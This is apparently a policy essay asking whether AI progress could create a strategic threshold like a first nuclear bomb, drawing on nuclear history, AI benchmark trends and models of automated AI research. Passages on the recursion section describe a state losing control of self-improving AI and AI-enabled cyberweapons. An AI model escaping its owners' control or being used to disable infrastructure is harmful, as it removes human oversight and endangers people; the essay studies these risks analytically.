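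After Japan surrendered, the American nuclear monopoly did not let the United States dictate terms to the Soviet Union. Stalin tightened his hold on Eastern Europe, and American diplomats failed to persuade him to accept international control of atomic energy. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the land routes to West Berlin, and the United States answered with an airlift. Robichaud's essay in Asterisk quotes a later recollection by Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, who was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

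The American nuclear monopoly may still have kept the Soviet army from moving further west, as its defenders argue, though there is no way to test this. But deterring an invasion is a much smaller achievement than overcoming a rival, and the evidence supports no stronger claim.

The American monopoly also ended earlier than American intelligence had predicted. A 1949 intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet weapon and 1950 as the earliest possible one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and the United States detected the test from radioactive debris in the air.

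American nuclear superiority was greater after the monopoly than during it. The US stockpile reached 299 weapons in 1950 and 1,169 in 1953, when outside analysts put the Soviet stockpile at about 120. A few bombs could destroy a few cities, but the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of over 20 million people and the occupation of much of its western territory. For threatening a country of that size, going from nine weapons to a thousand probably mattered more than going from none to two. A small state that only wants to deter an invader may need very few weapons, so it gets most of the benefit from the first ones.

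The hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion ignites a much larger fusion one, produced another jump in explosive power. The first full American test, in November 1952, released as much energy as about 10 million tons of TNT, roughly 500 times the yield at Nagasaki. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that burned some fusion fuel in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. By Grace's figures, the best explosive of 1960 was about a thousand times as effective as that of 1945. Yet the NPT does not distinguish between states that have hydrogen bombs and states that have only fission bombs. The hydrogen bomb brought a large rise in capability but a smaller rise in strategic value, because states with fission bombs could already destroy cities.

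### The case for a real threshold

Even so, governments still see the first bomb as different from other steps. Hymans, who knows the awkward cases well, still calls acquiring even a small arsenal "a revolutionary act in international politics". He observes that scholars try hard to explain why states "go nuclear", but nobody asks why states acquire aircraft carriers.

The behaviour of latent states supports him. About two dozen countries keep some ability to build a bomb, according to Robichaud, but only nine have bombs. For an advanced latent state, the remaining technical work is small compared with the work already done. If building a bomb were only another small step, more of these states would have taken it. Most have stopped just short because they would lose allies, trade or a neighbour's restraint. Some of these penalties come from the NPT and the sanctions behind it rather than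 from the weapon itself, so governments have made the threshold sharper by agreeing to punish anyone who crosses it.

The best evidence that strategic value rises steeply at the final step to a bomb is the contrast between North Korea and Iran. North Korea built weapons, and nobody has attacked its nuclear sites since. Iran stopped just short of building one. Israel attacked it in June 2025, the United States joined in, and a second war began on 28 February 2026. Levite and Dalton think Iran's leaders may reasonably conclude that stopping short left them exposed. If being close to a bomb protected a state nearly as well as having one, Iran should have been much safer than it was.

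Other differences between the two countries weaken the comparison. North Korea is allied with China and has enough artillery near Seoul to do severe damage in response to any attack, even without nuclear weapons. A bomb also doesn't deter every attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, when Israel probably had nuclear weapons.

Strategic value can also rise before a capability exists, because rivals respond to what they believe. Hymans reports that both liberal and neoconservative analysts used North Korea's supposed weapons to help explain why the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and left North Korea alone. If they were right, North Korea got some of the protection of a bomb years before it had one that worked.

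Hymans and Gratias, writing during Barack Obama's presidency, noted that Obama and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had drawn subtly different red lines for Iran. Obama said he would not let Iran obtain a nuclear weapon. At the United Nations in 2012, Netanyahu drew his line on a cartoon of a bomb, at the point where Iran would have enough medium-enriched uranium for one weapon and about 90 per cent of the enrichment work would be done. Each leader was choosing how much risk to accept along a continuous path.

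Events since the strikes have made the line even less clear. The IAEA has had no access to Iran's key nuclear sites since June 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to resume under an interim agreement between the United States and Iran (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). By November they had resumed only at the Bushehr power station. The agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, according to Weiss (2026) in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, published by the pro-Israel outlet World Israel News.

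The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, 440.9 kg, dates from June 2025. *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that the agency also admits it doesn't know exactly where one declared enrichment plant at Isfahan is, or whether it holds any nuclear material. Grossi told reporters in Vienna in November 2026 that he could not say where Iran's material was or what had happened to it, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

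Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (2026) found no verified evidence that Iran had used the gap to build a bomb. However, Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former senior official, said that Iran might enrich uranium to 90 per cent for propulsion systems. Holdren estimates that Iran could produce material for three weapons in about four and a half months with a quarter of its old stockpile and 1 per cent of its old centrifuges. Iran's enemies have fought two wars over the threshold, and inspectors currently can't tell them how far Iran is from it.

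### What kind of jump the bomb was

The first bomb was a jump in measured capability, since explosives improved several thousandfold in five years. Ambiguous cases such as Israel and India don't change that. But the jump happened once, for the world as a whole, and a state that builds its first bomb today is catching up with a known technology.

Inside each weapon, the chain reaction goes from dying out to growing explosively in about a millionth of a second. National programmes had no similarly sudden change. Enrichment proceeds gradually, and the American stockpile took four years to grow from 2 weapons to 170. Using critical mass as a model for AI progress therefore relies on the physics of the device rather than the history of the programmes.

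Governments drew the sharpest lines themselves. The 1967 date in the NPT, the 20 per cent enrichment boundary and the significant quantity each divide a continuous range at a chosen point. They still work reasonably well, because inspectors and diplomats need a line that everyone can name in advance.

The first bomb also brought a large gain in strategic value, though the gain was rapid rather than instantaneous. A state with a stronger enemy gains much of this value during the last few months of work and from its first few weapons. Some comes earlier, once rivals believe that the state is close, and the rest depends on having aircraft or missiles that can reach a target. For the United States facing the Soviet Union, the gain was spread over hundreds of weapons.

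This weakens the critics' contrast, because the nuclear threshold was never purely binary. It also lowers the standard for an AI equivalent, which need not be a single model or day that changes everything. Supporters of the comparison only need to find a fairly short stretch of AI progress over which a state's power to harm or resist its rivals rises about as steeply as it does for a country finishing its first few bombs.

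## Has AI capability risen smoothly, and can a smooth rise produce a step?

The critics assume that small gains in capability bring small gains in strategic value. Capability is easier to check than strategic value, because researchers have tested well over a hundred models since 2023.

### Two points at a time

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI builds it from at least four test scores per model, drawing on more than three dozen tests. It estimates how hard each test is from the results of models that took several of them, then gives each model the single score that best fits its results. According to Globaia, which charts the index, Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The units are arbitrary, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

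On this scale the best score has risen in nearly a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's estimate. Thirteen models held the record between that month and June 2026. Each new record typically added about 2 points, less than the uncertainty in each score. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, but their 90 per cent ranges (159.0 to 164.9 and 159.3 to 165.8) overlap almost completely.

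The line bends at the start. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best score until then was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 and the larger o1 reached 142.7 that December, so the frontier gained more than 12 points in six months. Models without such reasoning have improved by about 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024 and estimates a rate of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after, but warns that the early data are very uncertain.

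This is the clearest jump in growth rate in the AI record, and no state's position visibly changed because of it, which is a fair point for critics. But the jump roughly doubled the gap in points between rivals. Chinese models lag the leader by seven months on average. A developer that far behind trails by about 5 points when the frontier moves at 8 points a year and by almost 9 points when it moves at 15.

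A second bend may have begun. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives index scores of 173.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 169.8 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, both from November 2026. At 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, the frontier would have reached 167 to 168 by then, so Fable 5.2 is about 6 points, or five months, ahead of the trend. One model with an uncertain score can't establish a new trend, and Epoch AI refits the index as it adds models and tests, which can move older scores by a few points. But the claim that progress is steady has weaker support than it had in the summer.

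### How long a task can be

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Since 2023 the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days, which is about sevenfold growth a year.

That figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks. With METR's previous set, the doubling time over the same period was 165 days, or between four- and fivefold growth a year. When METR changed the tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although the models were the same.

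The time-horizon measurements are also less reliable for the strongest models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group publishes its measurements, describes figures above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks, and the strongest models had reached that level by May 2026. METR also skips some models because it lacks the capacity to test them, and its measurements of one recent model conflict. So time horizons can't settle whether growth sped up again in autumn 2026.

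Like the index, the measurements show a bend in late 2024. Epoch AI found that growth in the horizon sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the rate at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since. It attributes the speed-up to rapidly rising spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, because this spending can't keep rising as fast once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of all computing budgets.

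The index and the time horizon track much the same models, but the index rises in a straight line and the time horizon rises exponentially because they use different units. When Epoch AI compares the two, it takes the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns the exponential into roughly a straight line. Such a conversion keeps a smooth curve smooth but can greatly change its steepness. This is another reason why we can't infer from either curve how steeply strategic value rises.

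### From under 1 per cent to 79

Progress on single tests looks much less orderly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple, abstract computer games made by the non-profit ARC Prize. The games have no instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best AI score was Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.37 per cent, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 0.43 per cent.

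Scores then rose sharply. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in early July, and about two weeks later Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls this "a noticeable step-function change" in the capabilities of the leading models. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79 per cent, according to thezvi.

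All these scores come from the Standard harness, the software that connects each model to the test. It gives every model the same plain interface and lets each one keep only the notes it writes. The table shows the scores alongside the Epoch index for the models that have both.

| Model | Release | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.37% | 154.6 |
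| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.43% | 158.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 161.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | 161.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 173.4 |

The index rose by 4 points from Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5.5, while the ARC-AGI-3 score hardly moved. The ARC-AGI-3 score then almost quadrupled from GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Opus 5, even though the index rose by only half a point.

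The sudden gain was also narrow. On ARC-AGI-2, an older set of puzzles from the same organisation, Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent, slightly below GPT-5.6's 92.5. Fable 5.2's gains were similarly uneven. It scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 for Fable 5.1 ten weeks earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. But it did a little worse than Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench, a programming test.

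Some of the most dramatic figures come from changing the harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in what ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning turned off, 34 points more than at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Many news stories, including one of TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, which came from the Standard harness. OpenAI has also described tripling its score on the test by changing two settings.

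By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent and the best models from Google and Anthropic at 97 per cent or more. The page's figures for Astra and Fable 5.2 match their Provider Adapter scores, so these numbers don't extend the series in the table. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10 per cent and a new DeepSeek model scored 6 per cent. Some of the gap between these two and the leading models may also come from the harness.

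A government that looked for an AI threshold by counting only training runs would have missed Astra's jump from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent, because the model was the same for both scores. An owner could make a comparable gain in private, on a task more useful than puzzle games, just by writing better software around a model it already had.

### Why a smooth index and sudden tests can both be right

Statisticians who build indexes like Epoch AI's usually assume that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve:

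score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and s sets how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose s is 0.5, D is 160, and C rises by 14 points a year. A year before C reaches 160, the score is 0.1 per cent. When C reaches 160, the score is 50 per cent, and a year later it is 99.9 per cent. Most of the climb, from 10 to 90 per cent, takes about seven and a half months, even though C rises at the same rate throughout.

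Test designers make such climbs more common because they look for tasks that current models fail. ARC Prize says its series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level learning, so scores on each new test start close to zero by design. An index that combines dozens of tests smooths out these climbs, since scores on some tests are rising quickly while scores on others are near their maximum.

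Averaging can hide a jump in a single skill. If strategic value depended on one narrow skill, such as finding flaws in military networks, that skill could improve sharply while the index rose by its usual 2 points. The smooth index is good evidence that general capability hasn't jumped, but weak evidence about any particular skill.

Researchers had an earlier version of this argument. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. For example, models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family got almost every three-digit addition wrong until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then accuracy rose quickly. Extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted this rise.

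A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden rise came from the way researchers scored the answers. A sum counted as right only if every digit was right. If the chance of getting one digit right is p, the chance of getting all five digits of an answer right is p⁵, which stays low and then climbs steeply even when p rises steadily. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the improvement looked smooth. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing ways of scoring.

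The dispute continued in 2024, when Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that some abilities still appear abruptly under smoother scoring, once a model's error in predicting text falls below a certain level. Much recent progress has come from teaching models to reason rather than from making them bigger, so model size, the variable in the original argument, is no longer the obvious one to plot capability against. Testers have also learned to look beyond pass-or-fail results. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recorded games and reasoning traces from two models that had scored below half a per cent.

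Schaeffer et al. make a good case that an abrupt jump in scores can hide steady improvement. But all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right way to measure strategic value. Someone adding two numbers may not mind a small error, but an attacker who gets through all but one of the barriers around a control system has not gained control of it. In such cases the steep curve describes what the AI's owner can achieve, and partial credit would be misleading.

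### A task with 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. If a task of that length requires every step to succeed, allows no retries, and has the same chance p of success at each step regardless of the results of the others, the chance of completing it is p³².

| Reliability on each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.08% |
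| 0.90 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 72% |
| 0.999 | 97% |

On a task of about 30 steps that must all succeed, a system that improves from 0.80 to 0.90 reliability per step halves its error rate but still fails the task almost every time. Improving from 0.95 to 0.99 is a smaller gain in reliability per step, but it raises the success rate on the whole task from about one in five to nearly three in four.

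The curve is steep but continuous. When reliability is near 0.98, raising it by 0.1 percentage points adds about 1.7 points to the chance of success, and raising it by half as much adds about half as many. At a true discontinuity, the chance of success would jump by the same amount however small the improvement in reliability.

Real tasks violate all the assumptions, and retries matter most. If a system can notice a failed step and try it once more, the reliability of each step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, and the chance of completing the task rises from about 3 to 72 per cent with no improvement in the model. Someone who can make a hundred separate attempts at about 3 per cent each has about a 97 per cent chance that at least one works, as long as a failed attempt doesn't alert the defender. Easy retries therefore allow success earlier, at a lower level of capability, while a watchful defender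 delays it.

Failures also tend to cluster. ARC Prize found what it calls a "binary-like pattern" in which a leading model, once it understands how a game works, usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even on games they could solve. Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. If success on most steps depends on one insight, the steps can't be treated as independent, and the chance of completing the task could jump when a system gains that insight. The chance could also stay at zero for years if there is one step that no system can do.

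The speed of the climb depends on how fast reliability improves, and METR's time horizon allows a rough estimate. If the risk of failure is constant for each hour of work, a model has a 2⁻⁵, or 3 per cent, chance of completing a task five times as long as the ones it completes half the time. If its successors' time horizons double every 131 days, that chance rises to 18 per cent after one doubling, 42 per cent after two and 65 per cent after three, or about 13 months.

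This is slower than the three to six months a threshold state would need to build its first bomb. Rivals who were watching would have a year to strengthen their defences or catch up. But if the doubling time fell to one month, the same increase would take three months.

### Where a small lead counts most

For a system that breaks into networks, strategic value depends on its lead over the defence. Write A for the attacker's capability and B for the defender's, and suppose the attacker's chance of winning follows the same kind of S-curve:

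P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − B)))

If k is 1, an attacker who is level with the defender wins half the time, and one more point of capability raises that to 73 per cent, a gain of 23 percentage points. The same extra point adds only 0.4 percentage points for an attacker who is already 5 points ahead or 6 points behind, so the gain from parity is about 55 times as large.

This also explains how capability can rise enormously while strategic value stays the same. If attacker and defender both gain 14 points in a year, A − B doesn't change, and neither does the chance of winning. That chance changes when one side gains and the other doesn't, for example because the other side's software is old or its government has no access to the best models.

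The larger k is, the less luck matters. When k is large, the slightly better side nearly always wins, so a small lead helps almost as much as a large one. When k is small, even a big lead brings only modest gains. Nobody has measured k for cyber operations or any other military use of AI, so this example can show a sharp threshold or a gentle slope, depending on the value chosen.

The answer also depends on what the attacker needs to achieve. Suppose a state has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into each of 20 separate networks. If it needs only one break-in, perhaps to steal a secret, it has a 64 per cent chance of success. If it has to disable all 20 at once, perhaps before a surprise attack, its chance is practically zero. Even at 90 per cent per network, it would disable all 20 only about one time in eight. As the chance per network rises, spying therefore gains value early and gradually,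 while a disarming strike would gain most of its value late and steeply.

### How much the arithmetic proves

The two calculations show that smooth growth in capability does not imply smooth growth in strategic value. A state whose systems improve by 2 index points at a time could still find that an operation that nearly always failed last year usually works this year. Horowitz and Kahn need a further argument to rule this out.

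But the calculations don't show that any such step lies ahead, because they apply equally well to older technologies. A small advantage matters a great deal in combat between nearly equal fighter aircraft, and an amphibious landing has many stages that must all succeed. Yet aircraft and landing craft improved for decades without changing any state's position the way a first nuclear weapon does. Since the same reasoning would predict steps from many technologies, anyone who relies on it needs to explain why steps have been so rare.

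Part of the explanation is probably that a state's power rests on many tasks, including spying, logistics, air defence and persuading allies. AI's ability at each task rises steeply at a different time, so the total rises gradually, just as the Epoch index does while scores on individual tests shoot up. The bomb was an exception because one task, destroying a city, outweighed nearly everything else. AI could also be an exception if a single task mattered that much, or if some change brought steep gains on many tasks within the same few months.

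## Could the automation of AI research be the threshold?

A better method of building AI improves almost everything the next models can do, so AI research is the most likely source of steep gains on many tasks at once. Narayanan and Kapoor otherwise reject the comparison with the first bomb, but they accept that automating this research might bring sudden changes.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, base a national-security argument on this possibility. They use the term intelligence recursion for fully autonomous AI research and development, in which a large population of AIs designs the next generation. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Ten thousand copies would do as much work as a million human researchers. Even if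 this made progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would take a year.

They think a recursion that produced superintelligence could give a state what they call a strategic monopoly, including the power to cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents. It might do this by locating every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by shooting down its rivals' missiles. A slower recursion could still give its owner a dominant technological lead, possibly for years. One of their examples of a lesser advantage is a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure but leaves its nuclear weapons intact.

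Faster AI research would not deliver most of these weapons by itself. Finding submarines takes sensors in the ocean and missile defence takes interceptors, and somebody has to build and test both. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) concede that even AI far better than people might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. They are not sceptics, and they include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Software for breaking into networks needs few physical parts, so recursive AI improvement would probably bring its earliest gains in cyber operations.

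The owner of a recursion might also fail to control it, a problem that a state building its first bomb doesn't have. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state would lose control by default if it ran a recursion at full speed with the best safeguards available now.

### The last human tasks

Suppose that AI does a share f of the tasks in AI research, instantly and for free. Every other task is still necessary and takes people as long as before. People can then put all their time into the remaining share, 1 − f, so research speeds up by at most

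1 / (1 − f)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. The middle column of the table gives the result for several values of f.

| Share of research tasks automated | Largest speed-up if every task is necessary | Largest speed-up if tasks partly substitute for one another |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4× | 2.2× |
| 50% | 2× | 5.9× |
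| 90% | 10× | 370× |
| 99% | 100× | 130,000× |

If AI did its share of the work in negligible time, automating half the tasks would only double the speed of research. Going from 90 to 99 per cent would automate less than a tenth of the tasks but make research another ten times as fast. At 100 per cent, human speed would no longer limit research, and progress would depend on how fast the AIs could work. The tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine would therefore need only 90 per cent of tasks to be automated.

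The right-hand column uses a more general formula from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy. The largest speed-up is (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. If σ is 0, nothing can make up for a missing task and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. Tadepalli uses 0.61. Both columns are ceilings, which research would approach only with unlimited computing power. At 99 per cent automation the ceilings differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so any claim about how much the last human tasks will hold research back depends on σ, which nobody has measured well.

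The speed at which AI takes over the last tasks also matters. If AI started with 50 per cent of all research tasks and took over another 10 per cent of the total every year, the ceiling in the middle column would rise from 2 to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, then disappear in the fifth year. A steady process would end in a sharp change. If AI instead took over half of the remaining human tasks every year, the ceiling would double each year and never disappear. The tasks that people keep longest are probably the hardest to automate, which makes the second pattern more likely.

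### When AIs supply all the research

Amdahl's law treats the quality of the AI as given, but in a recursion the quality would also grow. Economists who study this use a model of how knowledge accumulates. Write A for the quality of AI software and R for all the research that anyone has done on it so far:

A = R^r

The exponent r is the feedback strength, the number of times A doubles when R doubles once. If AIs do all the research, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research in a month, then with suitable units dR/dt = A. Putting the two equations together gives the growth rate of A:

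(1/A) × dA/dt = r × A^(1 − 1/r)

So each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r). This is because each doubling of R takes twice as much work as the one before, but the AIs doing it have become 2^r times as productive. If r is more than 1, they finish in less time. At r = 1.2 each doubling of A takes about 11 per cent less time than the last, and at r = 0.8 it takes about 19 per cent longer.

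The next table assumes that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good.

| Feedback strength r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 3 years |
| 1.9 | 10 days | 21 months |

Crossing r = 1 does not produce a sudden event. If r is 1.2, the first two doublings finish less than a month earlier than they would if r were 1, and the difference becomes large only after several more doublings. If r is 1.9, the acceleration is dramatic, so it matters how far r is above 1, as well as whether it is above 1.

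Chan and colleagues work through a similar case. They use an average of published estimates that corresponds to an r of about 1.4 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. After about 17 months, software improves ten times as fast as at the start. But their calculation has a second exponent, λ, which measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. They use a λ of 1.4, so doubling the researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, as Tadepalli does, because people who work in parallel duplicate some of one another's effort. With λ set to 1 and the same r, reaching the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months instead of 17.

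### How strong is the feedback?

The average that Chan and colleagues use comes from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied the history of three subfields of AI. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. Two of their three 90 per cent ranges extend below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. They measured research effort crudely, by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield.

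These figures are probably too high for recursive improvement on a fixed stock of chips. Software and computing power improved together in the years that Ho and Whitfill studied, and some software improvements help much only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, brings large gains only when developers train with a lot of compute. An estimate that credits all of these gains to software overstates what software can do alone. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise r. Chan and colleagues can't tell which error is larger.

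Tadepalli's paper, dated 27 October 2026, contains the newest estimate. He objects that the usual model lets many weak researchers substitute for one strong one. Taken literally, it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much research AI does with a given amount of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improved, the tasks left to people would limit progress, and if only capability improved, the same chips would have to cover more and more tasks. For progress to keep accelerating with no extra people or chips, the return on each has to exceed 1.

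He estimates a return of 3.45 on capability (95 per cent range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 on efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress takes off in 49 per cent of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for almost half of the uncertainty. Progress takes off in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

The 49 per cent should not be read as the chance of an explosion, because Tadepalli leaves out two possible obstacles: the compute needed for experiments and the compute needed for training. Including them could only lower the figure. His capability estimate also relies on METR's time horizons, which METR considers unreliable for the strongest current models.

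But his model suggests a correction to Hendrycks and colleagues. In it, AI never does 100 per cent of the research, yet progress can still take off because the human share shrinks fast enough. If he is right, going from almost full to full automation has no special importance, and a treaty that banned only fully autonomous research would miss the point at which progress became self-reinforcing.

### How much AI research AI does now

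At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Chan and colleagues cite both figures, which are Anthropic's measurements of its own product. By Amdahl's law, automating 26 per cent of the work would make the whole at most 1.4 times as fast. The 80 per cent figure can't be used in this calculation because writing code is only one part of research.

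People who use AI for technical work report larger gains than that. In a METR survey, technical workers put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic staff who used the model Claude Mythos Preview reported about 4 times. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) judge that the figure of 4 is very probably too high. Such self-reports warrant caution because an influential 2025 study found that AI tools made software engineers less productive. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024, but more code does not mean proportionally better models.

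Direct tests of research skill have produced mixed results. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Leading models generally beat people on well-defined optimisation problems, even when people have 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but are much worse at finding complex faults in code. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced staff can finish in hours or days.

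Cunningham and colleagues, a group led by an economist at METR, have combined such evidence into a test of whether AI progress already sustains itself. They multiply three numbers:

- **The return on research.** Developers need about a third as much compute each year to reach the same result, and the resources they put into research also triple each year, so the return is about 1.
- **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** When algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, a model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
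- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the amount by which one more index point raises the output of AI research, and it is the least certain of the three.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is more than 1, which requires each index point to raise research output by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If research at Anthropic became four times as productive over that period, each point added about 9 per cent, and the product is about 0.6.

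Since the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, the true average may be lower still. But an average over two years hides any recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow, because a model that can run experiments adds more to research than one that only completes lines of code. In the six months to July 2026, OpenAI increased the share of its research compute spent on running coding models 100-fold, so it evidently thought they were worth the compute. Chan and colleagues say current systems have not reached the threshold but newer ones are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham's group for this, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

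Forecasts vary widely. In August 2025, a panel of experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the effective amount of compute behind AI would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and a panel of superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is of a different event, since an AI that can build its successor might not do it any faster than people do.

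Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress gradually from coding assistants to autonomous developers, but they disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The interviewers invited 182 people and found some of them by searching for papers that mention terms such as "intelligence explosion", so the sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously.

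### Chips, data and time

Even if AIs could do all the thinking, AI research would still need experiments. One outside estimate is that about 90 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. A million AI researchers would have to share the same chips, so most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested.

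Whether this would stop a recursion depends on how large the experiments must be. If researchers need bigger experiments each time the leading models grow, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone can't drive an explosion. More efficient algorithms alone wouldn't remove the obstacle, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers already use very small models to predict how large ones will behave, and that more research could improve these predictions. They admit that nobody has the data to settle the question.

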